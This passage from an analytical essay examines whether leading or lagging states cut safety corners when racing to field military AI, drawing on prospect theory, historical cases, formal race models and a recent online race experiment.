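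The workshops produced expert opinion, not accident statistics, but the basic claim is plausible. However, it applies to whoever adopts first, and that isn't always the incumbent. In carrier warfare, the pioneers were the rising powers, the United States and Japan. Geist and Lohn give a more recent example. In 2015, Russian television revealed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge thermonuclear warhead across an ocean and steer itself for much of the way, because communicating underwater is hard. Russia couldn't match American missile defences and precision weapons in kind, so it tried something nobody had fielded before. A challenger that wants to offset an incumbent's strengths may have to adopt a technology first.

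### Using more systems in more places

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a careful military can still have the most accidents if it uses AI more than others do. Accidents can add up in a large force. Scharre (2021) reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war from 2006 to 2020. Accidents caused nearly a third of all deaths among service members in that period, even though the country was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan for much of it. Scharre calls this "business as usual", because armed forces accept some deaths in training and testing as part of preparing to fight. The total means that a rich and experienced military can get used to a lot of accidents, though it doesn't prove that American forces are careless, since they are also among the largest in the world.

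Scale may also raise the risk per use. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the danger grows with the number and complexity of interactions. A military with 10 systems that exchange data has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 100 systems has 4,950. Testing each system on its own won't reveal a fault that appears only when two of them interact. But a military that uses its systems more also has more chances to find their faults. Whether the risk per use rises or falls with scale probably depends on how well the military learns from small failures.

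Danzig accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek technological superiority, but he denies that superiority is the same as security. The usual argument for superiority is that it deters rivals from attacking. But deterrence only influences people who are considering an attack, so it can't prevent a software fault. Danzig expects complex new technologies to produce accidents, unplanned behaviour and sabotage, and he thinks the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" a number of times.

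A state could become stronger and less safe if, for example, its new systems cut the yearly chance that a rival attacks it from 2% to 1% but raised the chance of an accidental war from 1% to 3%. Its total chance of war would rise from about 3% to about 4%. These numbers are invented, and Danzig doubts that anyone can estimate the real ones reliably. His argument is a good reason to count accidents when judging whether superiority is worth having, but without reliable estimates it can't show that the United States would be safer with less of it.

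He also has little faith in the usual safeguard of keeping a person in charge of the final decision. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he said that "error is as important as malevolence". He said the people who make these mistakes are often quite clever, but the technologies are so complex and opaque that nobody fully understands them.

Danzig adds that rivals almost always copy an innovation soon afterwards, and he expects them to have lower safety standards and less money for safety than the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that latecomers have an advantage. It also means that Danzig thinks challengers probably take more risk per use, though he makes one of the best arguments for worrying about the incumbent. He blames the pursuit of superiority for part of the total danger because it spreads technologies to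 states that will handle them less safely. How much of that blame is fair depends on whether those states would have developed the technologies anyway.

An incumbent doesn't always use the most AI. A challenger fighting a large war might use more autonomous drones in a month than an incumbent at peace uses in a year. The argument from geography is more closely tied to incumbency, because a state that defends a worldwide position must operate near other countries' forces. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) mentions the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz as places where drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents. The United States has had forces in or near all of them, and accidents there are more likely to escalate.

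### Fear of losing the lead

Incumbents may be especially willing to gamble because they have more to lose. This idea draws on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) developed to describe how people actually choose between risks.

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 95 people chose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of people took the certain 3,000. The researchers then turned the gains into losses, so that people chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. This time 92% gambled, although the gamble cost 3,200 on average.

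Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now. Most people avoid risk when gains are likely but take risks to avoid likely losses. Kahneman and Tversky asked only about hypothetical choices, but their results have held up well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the questions, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

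Suppose an incumbent that tests a new AI system thoroughly is certain to lose three points of its lead over a challenger, on some scale of military power. If it skips the tests, it has a 20% chance of keeping its whole lead and an 80% chance of losing four points because the system fails. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents gambled when given the same choice between losses, so leaders who think like them would skip the tests. Now suppose the challenger can gain three points for certain by testing, or take an 80% chance of gaining four by not testing. Most people in its position would test. The incumbent would therefore take more risk than the challenger, although both were competing over the same gap.

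The prediction changes if the challenger has a different reference point. A Russian leader who compares Russia with the Soviet Union may see catching up as recovering a loss, and so may also gamble. An incumbent might get used to a smaller lead and stop treating it as a loss.

Another difficulty is that preferences reverse when losses are very unlikely. Given the choice between a 0.2% chance of losing 3,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing 6,000, 70% of people preferred to risk the smaller loss. A leader might therefore gamble to avoid a probable decline but be cautious about a tiny chance of disaster. The leader's choice may depend on whether officials describe it as keeping a lead or as risking a catastrophe.

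Taliaferro (2004), in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, uses prospect theory to argue that when great powers intervene in distant regions that don't threaten their homelands, their leaders are trying to avoid losing power, status or prestige. These leaders often persist as the costs mount, and even take risks with other great powers to rescue a failing intervention. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* analysed 100 trade disputes that the United States had started, and found that American policymakers were more resolute when trying to avoid losses than when seeking gains. But this finding may not apply to weapons programmes, and the study had no comparison country, so it doesn't show whether Chinese or Russian officials would behave differently.

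Other scholars reach a similar conclusion without relying on psychology, through reasoning that a rational leader could follow. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, explains that leaders who see their military power declining relative to a rising adversary may prefer to fight now because they fear being weaker later. The temptation depends on how fast they expect to decline, how far behind they expect to fall and how likely they think a future war is.

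Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a dominant military power in decline. Copeland thinks Organski's power transition theory, which predicts that dissatisfied rising states will start wars, is wrong about the timing. A rising state has no good reason to attack early, because it can get what it wants more easily by waiting. Copeland finds that German leaders in both world wars attacked only after they saw Germany declining, and that a declining power brought on each of seven earlier major wars.

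Germany, however, is an awkward example of an incumbent. Copeland counts it as dominant because, by the estimates he cites, it was almost as powerful in 1914 as Britain, Russia and France combined. Organski saw it as a challenger to an international order led by Britain. Both descriptions fit, and the lesson for today's incumbents depends on which one matters. Copeland also thinks that when there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even if it is the weaker of the two. His theory is about decline, and a challenger whose economy has stalled can decline as easily as an incumbent.

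*Resurrecting Retrenchment* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) provides the main evidence against the idea that declining powers gamble. It identifies 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the world's largest economies and stayed down for at least five years. In 11 to 15 of those cases, the state retrenched, meaning it reduced its commitments abroad to match its means. Declining powers were 26% less likely than other great powers to start a dispute with another state. War broke out close to the change in rank in only one to four of the cases.

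The two sets of evidence are compatible, and together they suggest that most declining powers are cautious but a few are extremely dangerous. Copeland studies major wars and who caused them, so he can't tell how often decline passes peacefully. MacDonald and Parent start from cases of decline, which better shows how a typical declining power behaves. But they measure decline by economic rank, and a state can start to fear for its military lead long before its economy falls in rank.

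Neither work is about new weapons. A retrenching state that avoids disputes should have fewer accidents that escalate, but it may also want machines to replace people. MacDonald and Parent found that the armed forces of declining powers shrank by 0.8% over five years, while those of other great powers grew by 2.1%. A shrinking military that still has many places to guard might put an unreliable autonomous system into service sooner.

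### Defensive aims and cautious methods

An incumbent that adopts AI to protect its position can call its programme defensive, but it can still run a defensive programme carelessly. For example, an incumbent that gambles on skipping tests to preserve a shrinking lead does so for a purely defensive reason.

A defensive programme can also frighten other states, because the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Geist and Lohn describe American interest in using AI to track a minor nuclear power's mobile missile launchers. The United States might see this as protection against a country like North Korea, but Russia and China also rely on mobile launchers, and they fear that the same technology could eventually find theirs.

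Tracking the launchers isn't enough to destroy them, because they can move while a weapon is in flight. In RAND's model, even with large thermonuclear warheads and a ten-minute flight time, it would take three warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it. To use its tracking system, an incumbent would therefore have to base weapons close to its rival, where they would look like preparations for a first strike. The rival might launch its missiles before it lost them. This escalation risk exists even if all the software works correctly. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could reduce the risk with verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance.

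A challenger's defensive weapons can cause the same alarm. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant Status-6 as a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

### Cutting tests to stay ahead

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race in the usual sense. Scholars generally reserve the term for rivals whose military spending is growing abnormally fast, often by more than 10% a year. He cites an estimate that the US spent about $5 billion on defence AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, or roughly 0.7% of its defence budget. Those figures are old, but they don't affect his main argument that believing in a race is dangerous whether or not one exists.

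To field a system safely, a military should try out prototypes, then test the finished system in realistic conditions. If officials think a rival is about to field something similar, each month of testing seems to reduce their advantage. They may shorten the tests and accept a system that fails more often. A rival that sees this has a reason to shorten its own tests, which appears to confirm that the officials were right to hurry. Scharre calls the result a "race to the bottom" on safety.

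Scharre worries that American leaders encourage this. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief weapons buyer, wrote in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI was not having it. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also strongly emphasizes speed. Scharre would rather officials said publicly that unsafe systems endanger everyone, including the state that owns them.

Scharre's best example of shortened testing, the V-22 Osprey, did not involve a race with a rival. The aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Government auditors found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a rush to meet a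 funding deadline. An incumbent's own budget process can therefore shorten testing, as Scharre expects competition with a rival to do.

Pressure from rivals affects challengers as well as incumbents. Scharre warned in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the perception of a race would lead "everyone" to deploy unsafe systems. He and Horowitz think the pressure is usually strongest just before and during wars, when a new weapon might save lives or prevent defeat. In the Second World War, Germany took money from proven weapons to develop jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until the war was over. A state in that position is trying to survive, whether it entered the war as an incumbent or a challenger.

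### Whether a leader can afford to wait

Established bureaucracies often resist new technology, but Scharre argues that armed forces can be slow overall and still rush the steps that matter for safety. Resistance might prevent some accidents by keeping weapons out of service. The US Navy, for example, never armed its X-47B drone. But the F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, and it still went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, later called this "acquisition malpractice".

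Rich states can also pay for better testing, which is probably the strongest reply to the case against incumbents. Scharre himself thinks that Russia and China care less about safety than the United States does, and the US National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, expected them to test their systems less rigorously. But money only helps if a military spends it on tests and waits for the results. In 2019, a RAND assessment that Congress had requested found American testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where lives depended on them. The United States may still have been ahead of its rivals, even though its own testing was inadequate.

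A secure incumbent could wait. Geist and Lohn point out that when states develop a capability in peacetime, they can keep improving it after it first becomes usable. The incumbent could also let another state go first, then use its greater wealth to build a better version. Horowitz's argument about secure nuclear arsenals supports the same conclusion.

An incumbent will wait to adopt military AI only if it believes its lead is secure, and AI makes that hard to judge. Analysts can't assess a rival's software from satellite images the way they can count its ships and missiles. Horowitz and Scharre think this could make it harder for leaders to compare their forces with a rival's, although better intelligence analysis might make it easier. An incumbent that can't tell whether it is five years or six months ahead may hurry in either case, particularly if it expects a more reckless rival to adopt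 the technology first.

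## The case that the gap between rivals matters more than rank

Whether an incumbent is five years or six months ahead may matter more than the fact that it is an incumbent. In several formal models of technology races, a state's carelessness depends mainly on how close its rival is and how much it would hate to lose. The states in these models lead or lag in a single technology, and an incumbent or a challenger could be in either position.

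### The laggard's gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe a race between two states to be the first to use a new technology successfully in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and chooses in every period whether to deploy the technology or wait. If the race is still going at the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk of failure. A state at level 1 or 2 can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can instead deploy a less capable version, which it understands better. The more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides, such as an accidental nuclear war.

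The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad a state thinks its rival's victory would be. A disaster gives both states −1. Because *e* is between 0 and 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified version of the model shows why a laggard might cut corners anyway. Suppose a state at level 1 is sure to lose if it waits, and has one chance to deploy. Let δ₀ be the chance that deploying causes a disaster, and σ₁ the chance that it fails harmlessly, in which case the state loses. Then 1 − σ₁ is the chance that deploying ends the race, through either victory or disaster. Waiting gives the laggard −*e*, and deploying gives it −δ₀ − σ₁ × *e* on average. Deploying is better when

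*e* × (1 − σ₁) > δ₀.

Suppose δ₀ is 0.11 and 1 − σ₁ is 0.14. If *e* is 0.9, the left side is 0.126, so the laggard gambles. Lowering *e* to 0.5 reduces the left side to 0.07, so the laggard waits.

The gamble has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. But a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 considers losing nearly as bad as a disaster, so it risks little by gambling and could gain a lot.

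A slightly less capable laggard would give up. With 1 − σ₁ at 0.12, its chance of winning would be 1%, and the left side would be 0.108 even at the higher enmity, which is slightly too low to justify deploying.

In the full model, the laggard might catch up before the leader wins, which gives it a reason to wait, but the main result is similar. A capable laggard facing high enmity cuts corners on safety, while one with no hope of winning does not. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind accept that they have lost, but those only a little behind know they could win by taking a short cut.

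A laggard that catches up may become more careful, because it can use the same capability more safely. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a version one level below a state's knowledge has a 1% chance of causing disaster, compared with 11% for the newest version. If the older version still had a 14% chance of ending the race, the state's chance of winning would rise from 3% to 13%. Deploying the newest version instead would raise this only to 14%, with an 11% chance of disaster.

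Stafford and colleagues state the result formally in their Proposition 2, which compares a race between a state at level 2 and one at level 1 with a race between two states at level 2. Let δ₁ be the chance of disaster from the cautious version and σ₂ the chance that the level 2 version fails harmlessly. The proposition applies when δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is neither too low nor too high, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

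| *e* × (1 − σ₁) | What the states do | More dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold τ | The laggard deploys at once, but tied states deploy only the cautious version | The one with a gap |
| Above 2δ₁, up to τ | The laggard waits until it catches up, and tied states deploy the cautious version | The tied one |
| 2δ₁ or less | Both wait until one of them masters the technology | Neither, as there is no risk |

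The threshold τ lies between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, or between 0.02 and 0.15 in the numerical example. The lower limit is twice δ₁ because tied states each have an even chance of winning if they wait, so deploying early helps them only half as much as it would help a state that was sure to lose.

A race of this kind can have several stable outcomes, and the proposition compares the safest ones. Real rivals might do worse.

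### Deploying first to prevent a disaster

A leader that expects the laggard to gamble has a reason to deploy early, because winning would end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster.

The laggard in this example has an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of victory each time it deploys. If it keeps deploying while the leader waits, and neither learns anything more, the race has a 79% chance of ending in disaster. If the leader also deploys its cautious version in every period, it takes more risk than it would by waiting, but the chance that the race ends in disaster falls to about 43%.

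This works only if the leader has judged the laggard correctly. If the laggard would have waited, the leader could have waited safely too, and deploying early raises the chance of disaster from zero to about 7%.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster might not restrain either side. The model is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, but Tan thinks it may also apply to autonomous weapons. Let *V* be the value of winning, *c* the cost of deploying, π the chance that the technology is safe and *D* the harm from a disaster. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

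π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *c*,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. A state prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *c*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose π is 0.8 and *c* is 8, so that a state prefers to go first once *V* exceeds 10. If *D* is 40, deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds 20. When *V* is between 10 and 20, both states rush to deploy even though they expect it to make them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* were 400, the range would be from 10 to 110.

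A state that thinks it is safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, then with *D* at 40 it would go first once *V* exceeded 5. The worse the disaster it fears, the sooner it deploys. This is uncomfortable for American officials who believe that China and Russia test their systems less carefully, and Chinese and Russian officials may believe the same about the United States.

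The disaster term cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy at the same level of risk. If the rival would also wait, or if either side could use the time to make the technology safer, a larger *D* would again be a reason to wait. Tan describes states already near the end of a race that expect their rival to keep going.

### When safer technology adds to the danger

Making a technology safer can increase the total risk by encouraging states to use it, an effect called risk compensation. In the earlier arithmetic, *p* falls but *N* rises by more.

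Stafford and colleagues give an example with fairly low enmity (0.3). When deploying the most capable version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, there is a stable outcome in which both the leader and the laggard wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy the cautious version, which has a 5% chance of disaster. If engineers reduce the risk of the most capable version from 21% to 16%, it falls below the threshold of about 17%, where the only stable outcome is for both states to deploy that version immediately. With the paper's settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4% to about 17%.

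Further improvements would help, because the states are already deploying their most capable technology. But even if the engineers cut its risk to just over 5%, the total chance of disaster would still be about 5%, slightly higher than when the technology was four times as dangerous.

States that hate each other are more likely to use their most capable technology whatever its risks, so making it safer is more likely to help. Safety improvements are more likely to backfire between moderately hostile states, which might otherwise have held back from using the technology. In the model, reducing enmity never increases the danger.

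Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work on powerful weapons until it has reduced the risk substantially. Researchers could also concentrate on making a less powerful version safer, to encourage states to use it instead. Their argument implies that a safer system won't necessarily cause fewer accidents in total. Testing is still worthwhile, because it can also reveal that a system is too dangerous to deploy.

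### Close and decisive races

Other models give more reason to worry about evenly matched rivals. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) explains that states compete so hard over new weapons because a breakthrough can transform the balance of power. For example, the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, could have made Soviet nuclear weapons far less useful if it had succeeded. A related model in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998) finds that states devote more resources to developing a weapon when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, and both tend to try harder when the laggard catches up.

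Trying harder isn't the same as being careless, because a state can spend the extra money on tests. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, look at safety directly. In their model, each state starts with a certain capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. What remains is its performance. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

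1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 73% chance if *m* is 10 and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a little safety buys a much better chance of winning.

The size of the gap matters most clearly in the extreme case where the smallest lead guarantees victory and both states know each other's capabilities. The leader's chance of deploying safely is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard chooses a safety level that is only 1 − *e* times the leader's. With an enmity of 0.9:

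| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 1% | 89% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 10% | 0% |

In the basic model, the leader wins and only the winner deploys, so the chance of disaster depends only on the leader's choice. The laggard is always more reckless, but both states become more careful as the gap widens.

This seems to contradict the idea that a laggard becomes safer by catching up. But the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and have no time to learn, while a state in Stafford and colleagues' model catches up by understanding the technology better. A military that spent years testing its own targeting software might fit Stafford and colleagues' model. One that stole a rival's software could catch up in capability without learning when the software fails.

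When the loser can also deploy its technology, both sides have less reason to be careful, since each controls only part of the danger. This is often true of military AI, because a state that loses the race to field a system can still use its own version. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case in which they assume that autocracies care less than democracies about avoiding a disaster. In their model, a democracy would then take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

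### What rivals know about the gap

States can only respond to the gap they think exists. If they know each other's capabilities, states that are far apart can feel less pressure to cut safety, but those that are close may cut it drastically. If each knows only its own capability, a state that thinks it is weak will cut safety in case its rival is stronger. Open information is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races, which means above a decisiveness of about 6 with the settings that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot.

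The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, as a laggard would, because it thought it was behind. By 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

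Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans and British had a much clearer idea of how to build a bomb. The United States spent heavily on the project and worked in secret. If AI is similar, states may become less careful once they know which military uses work.

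These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to fit it. The missile race also shows a rapid build-up, not more accidents per missile.

### When the leader slows down

A state with a comfortable lead may prefer to pause even if its rival won't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause to make it safe. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control would be very bad.

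A wide gap changes the outcome. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states did the same thing, winning is worth everything to each state, and losing control would be as bad as winning is good. Under one of the paper's uncertainty settings, a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 81% of the time, which is better for it than racing with a 15% risk of losing control. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 19%, so the laggard races.

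The laggard is more reckless than the leader, but the total danger is small. The chance that the laggard wins and then loses control is less than 3%, compared with 15% if two evenly matched states both raced.

The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model keeps racing because racing always improves its odds, whereas a laggard with very backward technology in Stafford and colleagues' model would give up because it almost never succeeds.

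Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe a leader that lets its rival catch up. They model AI companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. Let α be how much a company gains from its own progress, β how much it loses from its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress. If the risk from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, endless racing is no longer stable, and the leader may hold back until its rival draws level. Between those values, either endless racing or a joint slowdown is possible.

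With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so even a fairly small risk could support a slowdown. Faster safety research encourages restraint here, unlike in the risk compensation example. But if safety starts too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

In this model, only the most advanced system can cause a disaster, so the laggard can race without adding any danger. That assumption may be reasonable for superintelligence, but it fits most military AI badly. A crude targeting system can kill the wrong people even if a rival has a much better one.

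Restraint also depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. Companies that can hide their progress find it harder to slow down together, because one could build a large lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find, in *Racing to Ruin*, that when each side thinks its rival may be one that never stops, and trust is low enough, every stable outcome ends in disaster.

### What the models assume

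All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president facing an election might make choices that harm the country in the long run. Sagan's work on nuclear accidents suggests that an air force might also hide test results from its own government.

Most models that compare leaders and laggards also assume a race with a single finish line. That assumption fits a weapon that would give its first user a decisive advantage much better than it fits drone-video analysis, where a state can fall behind one year and recover the next. Without a finish line, the laggard has less reason to gamble and the leader has less reason to pre-empt the laggard.

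The models also assume that states know the risks. A laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model knows that deploying carries an 11% chance of disaster, but a real military that has skipped its tests may not know whether the chance is 1% or 30%. They also assume that leaders weigh outcomes by their probabilities, although prospect theory suggests that people may gamble more readily to avoid a loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of how people behave in such a race.

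The most important assumption in Stafford and colleagues' model for comparing incumbents and challengers is that both states have the same enmity, meaning that they hate losing equally. The laggard differs from the leader only in what it knows. The model leaves rank out, so it can't show that rank is unimportant. If a challenger hated losing more than an incumbent did, it would gamble where an incumbent equally far behind would wait. The same would be true of an incumbent desperate to keep its position.

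Some of the results hold under more realistic assumptions. Stafford and colleagues get similar results when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, which is closer to an ordinary military accident, and when no level of knowledge is completely safe. With three states, the safest arrangement is sometimes two leaders and one laggard.

### Helping the laggard or widening the lead

The models present anyone trying to make a race safer with an awkward choice between narrowing the gap and widening it. Stafford and colleagues imagine growing hostility between the United States and China while one of them leads in an autonomous weapon. Other countries might reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, so that it can compete without gambling on safety, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up.

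Either policy could increase safety risk if it were only partly carried out. Helping a state with no hope of catching up might make it just capable enough to gamble on safety, while slowing down a cautious, close rival might leave it behind, frustrated and more willing to take risks.

Trying to hold a rival back can also make it more hostile. In the simplified example, a laggard with 1 − σ₁ at 0.13 and an enmity of 0.8 waits, because the product of the two, 0.104, is below the threshold of 0.11. Suppose export controls reduce 1 − σ₁ to 0.125 but raise enmity to 0.9. The product is now 0.1125, so the laggard gambles even though its technology is worse.

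Stafford and colleagues therefore warn against simply trying to change the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. A leader could do this by reassuring its rivals about how it would use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this option for the United States, mainly as a way to keep other countries from starting a war to prevent a decisive US lead. It also warns that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. Reassurance is difficult, though, because rivals have to believe the leader's intentions won't change after it wins.

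Sharing knowledge is another way to weaken the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies. It finds that if each published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace they would choose together. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less. But armed forces are very unlikely to publish everything they learn about their weapons.

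Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a narrower bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar exchange, in which states give up nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

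The pact can enforce itself because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing knowledge. The knowledge the laggard has already received helps keep that threat credible. If the leader only promised to pay, the laggard might not believe it. The pact also doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly, which is useful when software is easy to hide.

When winning would bring large rewards, though, the pact works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give up, while one that is far behind can't seriously threaten to resume the race. The leader also needs discoveries that are valuable enough to keep the laggard out of the race but don't help it much with the technology it has renounced. Such discoveries may be hard to find in AI, where the same methods and computer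 chips have both civilian and military uses.

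## Whether falling behind makes competitors cut corners

The prediction that a close laggard will gamble comes from models that assume everyone calculates perfectly. Real people might gamble out of panic, give up too early, or care more about what their rival has just done than about the size of the gap. Researchers have tested this prediction in laboratories and in professional sport, and recently in an experiment designed to resemble an AI race.

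### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted about nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points each round, and Unsafe always earned more than Safe.

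The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Tied players faced the same risk, but a loser could not suffer a setback.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both maximums, and 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

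The maximum may have mattered so little partly because a player could win with very little Unsafe play. Against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win by half a step. Even with a 90% maximum, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback. Playing Unsafe once was worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying.

### Copying the rival

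After their predictions proved wrong, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other factors that might explain the choices. Such results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who looks at enough patterns will find some by chance.

In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In a simple version of that analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which is enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

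The preregistered analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In this analysis, the effect of the rival's last move is much smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the player's own last move becomes the strongest predictor. People who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do so again, at least when their rival had played Safe and the two were about level. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although those differences could have begun with one player copying the other early on.

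A rival's gamble could plausibly encourage copying by adding to the stories people hear that link success with daring. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) suggest that people may take risks in a tournament simply because they have heard so many such stories that they think taking risks is how to win.

If governments copy each other's shortcuts, as Scharre fears, whoever cuts corners first could matter more than who is behind.

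### When leaders kept taking risks

How a lead affected a player's next choice depended on what both players had just done, so the results are more complicated than the experiment's title, which suggests that laggards were the reckless ones. The table adds up the relevant terms from the fullest analysis. A negative number means that a bigger lead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe.

| Moves in the last round | Effect of each step of lead | Change in the odds of Unsafe |
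|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | Down 26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | Down 8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | Up 19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | Up 23% |

Laggards clearly took more risk than leaders only in the first row, where both players had just been careful. Leaders tended to stay careful, while laggards were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round.

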